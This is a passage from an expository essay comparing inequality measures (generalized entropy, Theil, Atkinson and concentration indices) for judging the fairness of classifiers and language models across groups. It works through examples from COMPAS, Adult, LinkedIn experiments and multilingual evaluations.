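Before 2018, research on algorithmic fairness had mostly produced conditions that an algorithm either met or failed. Speicher and colleagues wanted to know which of two unfair algorithms was more unfair. They considered algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and gave each person a benefit score:

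benefit = prediction − truth + 1

Here 1 stands for the desirable label and 0 for the undesirable one. An applicant who deserves a loan but doesn't get one has a benefit of 0. Anyone who gets the label they deserve has a benefit of 1, and an applicant who gets a loan without deserving it has a benefit of 2.

Their example has ten users in three groups. The first classifier gives them benefits of 1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. (An illustration in the paper shows different benefits, but the ones listed here follow from the formula and give the total the paper reports.) With α = 2, the calculation within the groups is as follows.

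| Group | Benefits | Mean | Index inside the group | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Second | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1.25 | 0.220 | 0.625 | 0.1375 |
| Third | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.225 | 0.0375 |

The within-group part is 0.175. The between-group part, calculated from the three means, is 0.025, so the total is 0.2. The second and third groups are the same size, but inequality inside the second has nearly three times the weight of inequality inside the third because the second group's members receive more benefit on average. The weights add up to 1.05. Jin and colleagues note that the weights are guaranteed to add up to 1 only for the Theil index and the mean log deviation.

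The second classifier in the example gives benefits of 0 and 2 to the first group; 2, 0, 1 and 1 to the second; and 0, 2, 1 and 1 to the third. Every group averages 1, so the between-group part is zero. But the overall index is 0.3, since the classifier makes six mistakes, two more than the first classifier. A developer who looked only at differences between the groups would choose the second classifier, although it is worse by the overall index.

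### When closing the gap between groups raises the total

Speicher and colleagues turned this possibility into a general result in their Proposition 3.3, which compares two ways of choosing a classifier under the same accuracy requirement. The first minimizes total unfairness and breaks ties by choosing the classifier with the smallest between-group part. The second minimizes only the between-group part. If the two classifiers have different between-group parts, the second has a larger within-group part and a larger total.

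The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. The second classifier has the smaller between-group part. Its total can't be below the minimum, and it can't equal the minimum, because the tie-break would then have selected it. Its total is therefore larger, so its within-group part must be larger too.

This result is weaker than it sounds because it compares the second classifier with the one that has the lowest possible total, which developers rarely have. They usually start with a classifier trained for accuracy. The proposition doesn't establish whether closing the gap between groups would raise or lower the total from there, so that has to be tested by experiment.

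The 2018 paper's experiments used two datasets that were standard at the time. The Adult dataset covers 44,434 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS dataset, collected by the news organisation ProPublica, covers 5,786 criminal defendants after filtering, and the task is to predict whether each will commit a crime within two years. Speicher and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier (logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests) and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

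On COMPAS, the three classifiers had accuracies of 66, 67 and 65 per cent and total unfairness of 0.145, 0.151 and 0.134, respectively. As the researchers varied how many defendants logistic regression labelled low-risk, total unfairness reached almost 0.6, but the part between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded about 0.01. Dividing defendants into finer groups raises the between-group share of the total.

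They then applied an existing method that makes false negative rates more equal between white and non-white defendants, tightening the constraint in steps of 5 per cent. As the between-group part fell, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total unfairness also rose over part of the range, and at some settings it was higher than for the classifier without a fairness constraint. The effect therefore occurs in practice, though this was one method on one dataset and it didn't happen at every setting.

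Jin and colleagues later tried the reverse, training classifiers to be as accurate as possible while keeping total generalized entropy below a chosen limit. As they tightened the limit, the difference in false negative rates between groups shrank on COMPAS, but the difference between men and women on Adult grew. Limiting the total does cap the between-group part, as Speicher and colleagues had pointed out. But when that part is only a few per cent of the total, the cap is too loose to protect any group, so a developer who cares about both parts has to report both.

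Other researchers use only the between-group part of the decomposition. Liu, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, extended it to populations whose race, gender and other attributes are unknown. They replace each person's outcome with an average over the whole population, weighted toward people close to them in a social network, and then apply generalized entropy to these averages. They proved that total inequality still splits exactly, and that the entropy of the averages equals the ordinary between-group part when the network consists of separate groups. The method depends on people forming ties with others who share the attributes that matter.

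Practitioners can also compute the 2018 measure with AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM. It includes generalized entropy, the Theil index and their between-group versions, and computes them from the same benefit function.

### What the benefit function does to the result

The benefit function affects these results more than the choice of α does. Let e be the share of people whom a classifier labels wrongly, and let d be the share who wrongly get the desirable label minus the share who wrongly miss it. With benefits of 0, 1 and 2 and α = 2, the index is

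(e − d²) / (2(1 + d)²)

When the two kinds of mistake are equally common, d is zero and the total index is half the error rate. This is true of both classifiers in the ten-user example, which have error rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and total indices of 0.2 and 0.3. The total index then adds no information beyond accuracy.

When d isn't zero, the index favours giving people the desirable label whether or not they deserve it. Suppose a bank can't tell its applicants apart and one in ten would repay a loan. Refusing everyone is right 90 per cent of the time and has an index of 0.056, while lending to everyone is right 10 per cent of the time but has a lower index of 0.012. Speicher and colleagues proved the general result themselves, and concluded that the fairest classifier by their measure can be arbitrarily less accurate than the most accurate one.

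The benefits have the same variance, 0.09, in both cases. Lending to everyone gets the lower value only because it raises the average benefit from 0.9 to 1.9, and a relative index divides by the average. The formula has the same effect on COMPAS, where about 55 per cent of defendants did not reoffend. Labelling every defendant low-risk would give an index of about 0.06, less than half the value for any of the trained classifiers.

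Much of this depends on the 1 in the benefit function, which is there to keep benefits from being negative. Benefits of 1, 2 and 3 would preserve the order and spacing of the outcomes, but they can reverse a ranking of classifiers. Suppose one classifier wrongly approves 30 of 100 applicants and wrongly rejects none, while another wrongly rejects 15 and wrongly approves none. With benefits of 0, 1 and 2, the first has an index of 0.062 and the second 0.088, so the first counts as fairer. With benefits of 1, 2 and 3, the indices are 0.0199 and 0.0186, so the second counts as fairer.

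Speicher and colleagues acknowledged that other benefit values were possible and that the right ones would depend on the task. Jin and colleagues treated the constant as a setting to tune. When they fixed the penalty for a mistake at 5 and raised the benefit of a correct label from 8 to 10, the index fell. They recommend a fairly large constant and a low α because these make the index computed from a sample more likely to be close to its true value, but they warn that too large a constant makes unfairness hard to detect. These reasons are statistical and don't establish how much worse it is to be wrongly refused a loan than to be correctly given one.

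Using a constant above 1 in the benefit function has the clear advantage of keeping the mean log deviation finite. This index has the most interpretable within-group part, but it is unusable with the original benefits of 0, 1 and 2, because a single wrongful rejection has a benefit of 0 and makes the index infinite.

The small between-group parts are also easy to misread. Suppose two groups of equal size have average benefits of 0.9 and 1.1, so that wrongful rejections exceed wrongful approvals by ten percentage points in the first group and the reverse is true in the second. Most people would call that serious discrimination, but the between-group part at α = 2 is only 0.005, about 3 per cent of the total for logistic regression on COMPAS. Squaring makes modest differences between averages look small beside the difference between a right and a wrong decision.

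It's also doubtful whether the within-group part measures unfairness at all. To compare accuracy between groups, Speicher and colleagues use a benefit of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an evaluator scores every answer from Models A and B this way. At α = 2, the total then depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.106 for both models. The between-group part is 0.0124 for A and 0.0115 for B, so the within-group part must be 0.0009 larger for B. Replacing A with B would therefore appear to increase unfairness within languages, even though B only spreads the same number of correct answers more evenly across them.

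With only one answer per person, the index can't distinguish random errors from consistently worse service. Suppose a model fails on a tenth of questions in Danish. If the failures are random, every Danish speaker who uses the model for long enough gets about the same accuracy. If the failures fall mainly on speakers of one dialect, those speakers are worse served, and the spread within Danish is a real inequality. Evaluators can separate the two cases by averaging many answers for each person before computing the index. Scores for whole languages are already averages over many answers, so the decomposition is better justified when it divides languages into families than when it divides single decisions among groups of people.

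## The case for the Atkinson index

In his 1970 article, Atkinson argued that every measure of inequality rests on some concept of social welfare, and that economists should start from that concept. The Gini and Theil formulas imply that some people's gains matter more than others', but readers have to work out how much more. Atkinson instead began with a judgement about how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, and derived his index from it.

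Whoever assesses the distribution makes the judgement. Dalton had added up the welfare that people get from their incomes. Aaberge and colleagues explain that Atkinson instead applied his function directly to the incomes and treated it as a social planner's preferences. For a language model, the function describes how an evaluator values each level of accuracy, and the evaluator doesn't have to claim to know how satisfied the users are.

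This argument doesn't by itself favour Atkinson's index over the others. Aaberge and colleagues note that John Weymark (1981) and Menahem Yaari (1987) later gave the Gini an equally convincing welfare justification. The advantage of Atkinson's index is that its judgement is a visible parameter, which others can dispute or change.

### From a judgement to a formula

Let u(x) be the value that an evaluator places on a score of x. It rises with x, but each further gain adds less. The equally distributed equivalent, xₑ, is the score that satisfies

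u(xₑ) = (1/n) Σᵢ u(xᵢ)

The index is 1 − xₑ/μ, the fraction of the mean score that the evaluator would give up to have equal scores.

Dalton had compared amounts of welfare, so his result depended on where the welfare scale's zero was set, which is arbitrary. If u(x) = 2 − 1/x, the average of u for Model A is 0.750. It would be 0.788 if all four languages scored 0.825, so Dalton's ratio is 1.05. Adding 8 to u doesn't change which gains matter most, but it lowers the ratio to 1.004. The equally distributed equivalent is 0.800 with either version of u.

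Atkinson also required scale invariance, which restricts u to power functions and the logarithm. The index is then

A(ε) = 1 − (1/μ) × [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

where ε is the inequality aversion. At ε = 1, the geometric mean replaces the expression after the multiplication sign. At ε = 2, the equivalent is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. The reciprocals of Model A's scores average 1.25, so its equivalent is 0.800. Model B's average 1.241, which gives 0.806.

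| Aversion | Equivalent, A | Equivalent, B | Index, A | Index, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.819 | 0.820 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.084 | 0.054 |

Model A is more unequal at every positive level of aversion. As aversion grows without limit, the equivalent approaches the score of the worst-served group.

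### Why the Gini ranks the models differently

Model A's scores become Model B's through an equalizing transfer to the language at 0.60 and then a change that widens the gaps among the higher-scoring languages. The table gives each index at each stage.

| Index | Model A | After the first step | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.076 |
| Theil | 0.0133 | 0.0051 | 0.0115 |
| Atkinson, aversion 2 | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.023 |

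For the Gini, the second step has one and a half times the effect of the first, so B ends up more unequal. For the other two, the first step has the larger effect because it happens lower on the scale.

The same difference appears in the value each index gives to a small improvement. As with the Gini, multiplying the mean by one minus any of these indices gives an overall score for a model, and the effect of each group's gain on that score is its weight:

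- For the Gini, it is the rank weight: 7, 5, 3 or 1 with four groups.
- For the Theil index, it is proportional to 1 − ln(x/μ), so the weights of two groups differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their scores.
- For the Atkinson index, it is proportional to 1/x^ε. At aversion 2, a gain at 0.60 counts (0.90/0.60)² = 2.25 times as much as a gain at 0.90.

The next table covers a hypothetical case in which three languages score 0.90 and one scores less. It shows how much a small gain for the worst-served language counts, as a multiple of what the same gain counts for one of the others.

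| Worst-served language | Gini | Theil | Atkinson, aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 7 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 1.44 | 2.25 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 2.34 | 9 |

The Gini's ratio is 7 throughout because a language at 0.90 that improves alone becomes the best-served of the four. (If all three improve together, their average weight is 3.) An evaluator who thinks a group's claim to improvement should grow with its shortfall has a reason to prefer the Atkinson index. The Theil index also meets that requirement, but its weight turns negative for a group that scores more than about 2.7 times the mean, so improving that group would lower the model's overall score. Under the Atkinson index, improving any group raises the overall score.

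Public health researchers face the same choice. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with four groups of equal size whose smoking rates are 50, 40, 30 and 10 per cent. One programme cuts the second-highest rate from 40 to 30, and another cuts the highest from 50 to 40. The Index of Disparity, which averages each group's distance from the lowest rate and divides by that rate, falls by 11.1 per cent in both cases. The mean log deviation falls by 5.2 per cent for the first programme and by 15.6 per cent for the second. Researchers who report only the Index of Disparity therefore treat the programmes as equally good, perhaps without meaning to.

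Harper and colleagues call the mean log deviation "prioritarian" because, they say, it gives more value to improvements in less healthy groups. But in their example, any index that obeys the transfer principle would show less inequality under the second programme. The first programme leaves rates of 50, 30, 30 and 10, and the second leaves 40, 40, 30 and 10. Moving ten points from the highest group to one of the groups at 30 turns the first set of rates into the second. The example is better evidence against the Index of Disparity than for any particular alternative. Harper and colleagues also give broader advice that still applies to model evaluation, which is that researchers should state the judgement behind a measure and avoid relying on a single one.

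### Generalized entropy and subgroups

The Atkinson index is a rescaled generalized entropy index. With α = 1 − ε,

A(ε) = 1 − [1 + α(α − 1) GE(α)]^(1/α)

and at ε = 1 it is 1 − exp(−mean log deviation). The two indices therefore rank any pair of models in the same order, even if the models' means differ. The Theil index has no counterpart because it would correspond to an aversion of zero, at which the Atkinson index is zero for every list. Every positive aversion corresponds to an α below 1, so the Atkinson family leaves out the generalized entropy indices that respond most to differences near the top.

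Rescaling gives the index a more useful unit, a fraction of mean accuracy, but the index is then no longer additively decomposable. In an additively decomposable index, inequality within and between groups adds up to the total, with weights that depend only on the groups' sizes and means. Suppose a model scores 0.60 and 0.90 on the two languages in one family, and 0.90 on both languages in another. At aversion 2, the index is 0.0400 within the first family, zero within the second and 0.0083 between the family averages. The total is 0.0303, so the first family's inequality would need a weight of 0.551 to make the parts add up. If the scores in the first family were 0.70 and 0.80 instead, its average would be the same, but the weight would have to be 0.542.

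The Atkinson index is still subgroup consistent. Replacing each family's scores with that family's equivalent, here 0.72 and 0.90, leaves the overall equivalent at 0.800. More inequality inside a family lowers its equivalent, which lowers the overall equivalent and raises the index.

Applied papers don't always distinguish the two properties. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes the index as "subgroup decomposable" and as an average of the indices for subpopulations. In the example above, that average would be 0.020, which omits the inequality between families. The paper's calculations don't depend on this claim. The researchers sum x and x^(1−ε) across users and compute the index from the totals, which is exact.

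### Inequality in LinkedIn's experiments

Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied the index at LinkedIn. The company runs A/B tests, in which some users get a new feature and others don't, and compares the average results. The researchers also compared the two groups' Atkinson indices for measures such as site visits, because a feature can leave the average unchanged while driving some people away and making others more active.

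The aversion was set by asking decision-makers to imagine a company that expects a million sessions a week, 95 per cent of them from half of its users. An alternative plan would cut that share to 70 per cent but also lower the total. The lowest total that a person would accept reveals their aversion. A minimum of 910,000 sessions implies an aversion of about 0.2, while 749,000 implies 0.5 and 476,000 implies 1. An aversion of 2, which takes only 3 per cent off Model A's accuracy, would mean accepting 226,000. An aversion that seems moderate for accuracy scores can therefore be extreme for data as unequal as website visits.

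The researchers interpret a rise of 0.01 in the index as equivalent to losing 1 per cent of sessions. This is nearly right when the index starts close to zero, but a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 is equivalent to losing 2 per cent, because the 0.01 comes out of a remaining 0.50.

They also estimated each feature's effect on the whole site, since an experiment can reduce inequality among the users it includes and still widen the gap with everyone else. For example, a feature tested only on moderately and highly active users might help the moderately active ones. The two groups would become more equal, but both might move further ahead of the least active users.

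Over more than a year, LinkedIn's team analysed thousands of experiments and reviewed those with the largest effects at monthly meetings. One attempt to promote a feature had no average effect on the rest of the site but increased inequality in engagement, and the company eventually cancelled it. Improvements to speed and reliability often reduced inequality, probably because the least active members had slower devices and internet connections. Alerts about new jobs also reduced it, and helped members with weaker professional networks more than those with stronger ones. LinkedIn multiplied the published effects of the alerts by a random number for confidentiality, so only their directions are informative.

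These results show that the index can detect unequal effects without a list of groups to check. They are weaker evidence about who was better served, because engagement is a doubtful measure of benefit. For example, combining notifications for the most active members lowered the index by making those members less active, without benefiting anyone else.

### Welfare as a training objective

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, questioned whether developers should minimize inequality at all. They adapted John Rawls's thought experiment, in which someone behind a "veil of ignorance" chooses between societies without knowing which position they will occupy. In their version, the person chooses between algorithms, knowing they will be one of the people affected, picked at random. If one algorithm gives five people a benefit of 0.80 each and another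 gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30, every inequality index favours the first. A person behind the veil would probably choose the second, because it leaves only one of the five worse off, by 0.02.

They therefore proposed judging an algorithm by the average of u over everyone it affects, using Atkinson's power function with an aversion between 0 and 1. They proved that this welfare measure ranks algorithms with the same mean benefit in the same order as the Atkinson index. When the means differ, a higher mean also raises the welfare measure. In the example, the unequal algorithm's equally distributed equivalent is 0.97 at aversion 2 and stays above 0.80 until the aversion reaches about 64.

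Heidari and colleagues trained five types of classifier on the COMPAS data and found that the classifiers ranked the same by welfare as by the Atkinson index with aversion set to 0.2. The mean benefits were all between 0.89 and 0.97, so the result is weak evidence of how often the two measures would disagree in practice. Their method does have a practical advantage, because a minimum level of welfare can be written as a convex constraint. A developer can therefore train a model under that constraint with standard methods and be sure of finding the best solution.

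As the required welfare rose, the Atkinson index fell, and so did the gap in false negative rates between racial groups. But the model's constant term also rose, which improves the predicted outcome for everyone, whether or not they deserve it. With this benefit function, giving everyone the desirable label produces the most welfare. Speicher and colleagues' benefit function had the same problem, and changing the index doesn't solve it.

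Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, gives a more general reason to use Atkinson's equivalent. He starts from axioms for combining groups' scores into one number. Several are uncontroversial, such as the axiom that improving a group's score should not make the combined score worse. Together with the transfer principle, these axioms leave only the power means of order 1 or below, which are the equally distributed equivalents of the Atkinson family. A developer who accepts the axioms can maximize the equivalent directly, without trading accuracy against a separate inequality penalty.

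The most contentious axiom is the independence of unconcerned agents, which requires that if two models give some group the same score, that score does not affect which model ranks higher. The Gini violates it: in the earlier example, adding two languages at 0.70 reversed the ranking of A and B. Anyone who defends the Gini's rank weights will therefore reject the axiom. Cousins regards the power mean as effectively the only reasonable family, but that conclusion depends on accepting this axiom.

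Wei's later *Measure of Morality* (2026) derives both the Gini and a generalized Atkinson index from axioms, which suggests that the disagreement will be about which axioms to accept.

### Who sets the aversion

Wei also asks which is more unequal, (10, 10, 10, 1) or (10, 1, 1, 1). Equalizing the second list requires redistributing a larger share of the total, but the first seems especially bad because one person bears all the disadvantage. The Atkinson index can rank either list as more unequal, depending on its inequality aversion parameter. At aversion 1 the values are 0.27 and 0.45, so the second list is more unequal. At aversion 2 the values are equal, at 0.603. At aversion 3 they are 0.75 and 0.65, so the first is more unequal. The choice of parameter therefore determines whether a model that fails one language in four is rated more unequal than a model that fails three.

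Atkinson suggested using a leaky bucket to think about inequality aversion. The bucket loses some of the money it carries from a richer person to a poorer one. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, considers a person with twice the income of another. At an aversion of 1, a transfer is worthwhile if no more than half the money leaks, and at 0.2 the limit is 13 per cent. Developers make similar trade-offs when they retrain a model. Suppose a language scoring 0.90 loses two points for each point gained by a language scoring 0.60. An evaluator with an aversion of 2 would accept small changes of this kind, because each point gained counts 2.25 times as much as a point lost. At an aversion of 1, it counts only 1.5 times as much, so the evaluator would refuse.

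Such questions make the parameter easier to understand, but they don't settle who should answer them. LinkedIn asked its own decision-makers, and its users might well have answered differently. An adjustable parameter also lets a developer pick the value that makes its model look best. *When the technical is also normative* describes this risk for health inequality indices, where analysts may report whichever measure best supports their conclusion, and recommends stating the value judgements openly. Using a conventional value doesn't remove the judgement. Harper and colleagues point out that the concentration index's standard setting of 2 is as much a moral choice as any other.

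Creedy recommends reporting the index for a range of aversion values, because rankings can reverse in ways that are hard to predict. In his example of eight incomes (5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000), raising the third-lowest from 20 to 25 reduces the index at low aversion but increases it when aversion is above 3.9. At high aversion, the index mostly reflects how far the poorest person is below the mean, and the raise widens that gap by increasing the mean. Similarly, an improvement for a badly served language can make a model look more unequal if an even worse-served language does not improve.

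A range of values for the inequality-aversion parameter would often be enough to compare models. Evaluators who disagree about the right value can still agree that model A serves groups more unequally than model B if the ranking holds across the range. If the ranking reverses, they can report the value where it does.

### Scores of zero

At an aversion of 1 or more, a single score of zero makes the equivalent zero and the index 1, whatever the other scores are. The formula is strictly undefined in this case, so Cousins adds a small amount to every score and takes the limit as that amount shrinks to zero. A model that fails completely in one of four languages then gets the same value as one that fails completely in three of them. This makes the index useless for single answers marked right or wrong, since any population with one wrong answer would get the maximum.

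When the aversion is below 1, the index still distinguishes between models that score zero for at least one group. At 0.5, it is 0.25 for a model with group scores of 0, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, and 0.75 for a model with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.90. Heidari and colleagues, who assigned wrongful rejections a benefit of zero, kept the aversion in this range. But this restriction settles a moral question for a technical reason, because it excludes evaluators who care more strongly about the worst-served groups.

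Another remedy is to replace zeros with a small positive number, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. At aversion 2, replacing the first model's zero with 0.05 gives an index of 0.75, and replacing it with 0.01 gives 0.94.

The equivalent is also hard to estimate when a group's score is near zero. Suppose one group always gets correct answers and another gets them 1 per cent of the time. The equivalent at aversion 1 is √(1 × 0.01) = 0.10. If the second group's score is estimated from 100 questions, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the answers will be correct, which would make the estimate zero. With one correct answer the estimate would be 0.10, and with two it would be 0.14. Cousins proved that when groups have unequal weights, the number of questions needed for a given precision can be arbitrarily large.

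Small groups cause similar problems in training. Cousins trained classifiers on the Adult data to minimize a corresponding measure of errors, raising the weight on the worst-served racial groups in steps. Black people, 9.6 per cent of the sample, gained most at first, and results for Native Americans, about 1 per cent, improved sharply at higher weights. The classifiers also overfitted more as the weight rose, so their results on the training data increasingly overstated how well they served the small groups on new data.

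## The case for the concentration index

The Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices all obey the anonymity axiom, so each gives Model A the same value whether the richest or the poorest of the four groups speaks the language it serves badly. Supporters of the concentration index reject that axiom because they think unevenness matters most when it adds to a disadvantage people already have. Poor households that get a wrong answer from a model often can't pay a professional for a right one, the way rich households often can.

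The case for the concentration index comes from health economics. In *On the Measurement of Inequalities in Health*, Wagstaff, Paci and van Doorslaer (1991) responded to a dispute over whether health inequality in Britain had grown since the 1930s. Researchers using different measures had reached opposite conclusions, and one team had found that the Gini coefficient for age at death in England and Wales had fallen since 1941. Wagstaff and colleagues pointed out that the Gini falls whenever a sick person gets healthier and a healthy person gets equally sicker, even if the first is a professional and the second an unskilled labourer. The Gini could therefore have fallen while the gap between social classes widened. In their view, many people worry about health inequality because it mirrors social position, not simply because health varies.

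They require a measure, at minimum, to reflect social position, cover the whole population and not only the top and bottom classes, and respond when the classes change in size. The Gini index fails the first requirement, and the popular ratio between the top and bottom classes fails the other two.

### The concentration curve and the formula

A concentration curve is a Lorenz curve that ranks people from poorest to richest instead of from worst-served to best-served. It plots the share of the total benefit that the poorest x per cent receive. The concentration index is twice the area between this curve and the diagonal, with any area above the diagonal counted as negative.

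The table shows what happens to Model A when its one badly served group, at 0.60, has different positions in the income ranking.

| Group scoring 0.60 | Share of poorest 25% | Share of poorest 50% | Share of poorest 75% | Concentration index | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 18.2% | 45.5% | 72.7% | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Second poorest | 27.3% | 45.5% | 72.7% | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| Second richest | 27.3% | 54.5% | 72.7% | −0.023 | 0.068 |
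| Richest | 27.3% | 54.5% | 81.8% | −0.068 | 0.068 |

The formula is

C = 2 cov(x, R) / μ

where x is a group's score, μ is the mean score and R is the group's relative rank, meaning the share of the population that is poorer than the group plus half of the group's own share. Four equal groups have ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the poorest group scores 0.60, the covariance of score and rank is 0.0281, and 2 × 0.0281 / 0.825 = 0.068.

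The concentration index equals the Gini when ranking the groups from poorest to richest also ranks them from worst-served to best-served. For any other order it is lower, and it can fall as far as minus the Gini. Because it can be negative, it isn't an inequality index by the usual definition. It also replaces the transfer principle with a different one, under which moving benefit from a richer group to a poorer one always lowers the index, even if the poorer group was already better served.

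Multiplying the mean by (1 − C) gives an overall score, as it does for the Gini. The weights are again 7, 5, 3 and 1, but the largest goes to the poorest group rather than the worst-served one. *Examining socioeconomic health disparities using a rank-dependent Rényi index* (2015) describes an extended version that Wagstaff introduced in 2002. It has an adjustable parameter ν for aversion to socioeconomic inequality, which is 2 in the standard index. Raising ν to 3 changes the weights to 37, 19, 7 and 1. If the poorest group is the badly served one, this raises Model A's index from 0.068 to 0.119.

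With these weights, if Model A's richest group is the one at 0.60, the overall score is 0.881, higher than the 0.825 of a model that serves all four groups equally well. Someone who thinks poor people have the stronger claim to good service might accept that, but an evaluator who wants equal treatment should aim for an index of zero and treat a negative value as a failure too.

### Ranking the groups

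Evaluators must rank the groups before they can compute the index, and they must be able to defend the ranking. Some health services have a ready-made one. *Supporting long-term condition management* describes how the developers of a model for patients with chronic lung disease compared its performance across the ten bands of Scotland's official deprivation index, which combines income, employment, health, housing and other factors. Evaluators using these bands must still choose whether to rank patients relative to the sample or to the whole country. More than 55 per cent of the patients in the training data lived in the two most deprived bands, so they fill the lower half of a ranking based on the sample but only the lowest fifth of one based on the country.

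Languages are harder to rank, because ranking them by speakers and by digital resources can give different orders. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models available for each language on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in the number of models (both on logarithmic scales). Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and ten models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, which has around 31 million speakers. Suppose Model A's badly served language has the most speakers of the four and the fewest digital resources. Model A's index is then −0.068 if the evaluator ranks by speakers and 0.068 if the evaluator ranks by resources.

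Ranking languages by number of speakers or by digital resources does not obviously rank them by disadvantage. A small language can have prosperous speakers. Digital resources are a better measure of disadvantage, but they are also a likely cause of good performance, since models learn from text. An index based on them would measure how closely a model's accuracy follows its training data. Developers will want to know this, but it differs from the moral claim that motivates the index. The average income of a language's speakers fits that claim better, though it hides the differences between speakers.

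Some categories have no natural order. The face recognition audit covered eight groups by race and sex, and computing a concentration index for them would require first deciding which races rank above which. Ranking ethnic groups by average income would produce a number, but bad service to a relatively prosperous minority would then count as an improvement. People can justifiably complain about a system that fails to recognise them, whatever they earn.

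Even with a good ranking, the index can miss large differences. Suppose Model B's scores, from the poorest group to the richest, are 0.70, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70. The concentration index is zero, while the Gini is 0.076. Wagstaff and colleagues gave a similar example in which only the middle of three social classes had worse health, and they accepted the result because health did not rise or fall with class. But Model B still serves the poorest group badly, and good service to the next group doesn't make up for that. The concentration curve shows the problem because it lies below the diagonal for the poorer half of the population and above it for the richer half. Evaluators who use the index should therefore publish the curve as well.

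### What the index would summarise

No published evaluation of an AI model seems to have used the concentration index. *Fairboard* (2026), a framework for assessing medical models, takes seven inequality metrics from health economics, including the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices, but not this one. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* uses four measures that would all stay the same if the accuracies were shuffled among its 59 countries. *Digital Divide* (2023) computes the index, along with the corrected versions by Wagstaff and Erreygers, but for internet use among Canadians of different incomes. The most similar measure in an AI study is probably one in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), where AI agents allocate medical resources among eight patients. The measure gives the poorest patient a weight of 0.385 and the richest 0.048.

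The index could summarise many existing results. In an early example, *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. They divided the photographs into income brackets of about 2,370 images each and counted a system as correct if any of its five best guesses matched the item. In all six systems, accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. Soap often looked different in poor and rich households, and toothbrushes appeared in homes without bathrooms. Part of the gap may have come from the labels, since some photographs labelled "refrigerator" showed pots that people used to keep things cool.

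Recent language models show the same pattern. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that the models' errors were smaller for richer countries. For Google's Gemini, the correlation between error and GDP per person was −0.52. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with multiple-choice questions about the grammar, sounds and vocabulary of 2,660 languages, and sorted the languages into six classes by digital status. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation between status and accuracy was 0.227 across all the languages, but 0.734 in a sample of 100 for which many more questions were available.

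The weak correlation in the full set is partly due to noise, since many of the languages had only a few questions each. This noise harms the concentration index less than the Gini. Chance alone can make the Gini positive, but these errors are unrelated to digital status, so they push the concentration index up as often as down. They do make it less precise, and Kakwani, Wagstaff and van Doorslaer (1997), in *Socioeconomic inequalities in health*, derived the variance estimates needed to judge how much. The ranking also hardly separates the languages in the full set, because nearly nine tenths of the classified ones are in the lowest class.

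*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) contains enough detail to calculate a rough index. Chen and Jumelet tested in 101 languages whether models assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical version of it. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest model in each of six families, before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions.

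| Amount of web text in the language | Languages | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Middle | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| High | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| Highest | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |

If every language counts equally and differences inside each tier are ignored, the concentration index is 0.085 before post-training and 0.087 after it. Chen and Jumelet conclude that post-training hurts languages with few resources the most, yet the index hardly changes. The change is small partly because guessing gets half of these questions right. If we subtract 50 points from every score to leave only the accuracy above chance, the index rises from 0.220 to 0.239.

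Medical models have done worse for poorer patients in some studies and better in others. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review, reports that asthma models had an error rate 1.35 times as high for children in the lowest socioeconomic quarter as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41 per cent of the poorer children and 24 per cent of the others. But in *Genetic and Survey Data Improves Performance of Machine Learning Model*, a model for long COVID did better for people earning $50,000 or less. It scored 0.947 for them and 0.841 for higher earners at separating patients with the condition from those without, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If the two groups were the same size, the concentration index of these scores would be −0.030.

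### Slopes, gaps and correlations

These researchers showed that performance varied with income or resources by reporting gaps, slopes and correlations, without needing a concentration index. A sceptic could argue that these measures show the same variation more clearly than the index would.

For a regression slope, the reply is almost literally true. Wagstaff and colleagues showed that if β is the slope of a line fitted to scores against relative rank, then

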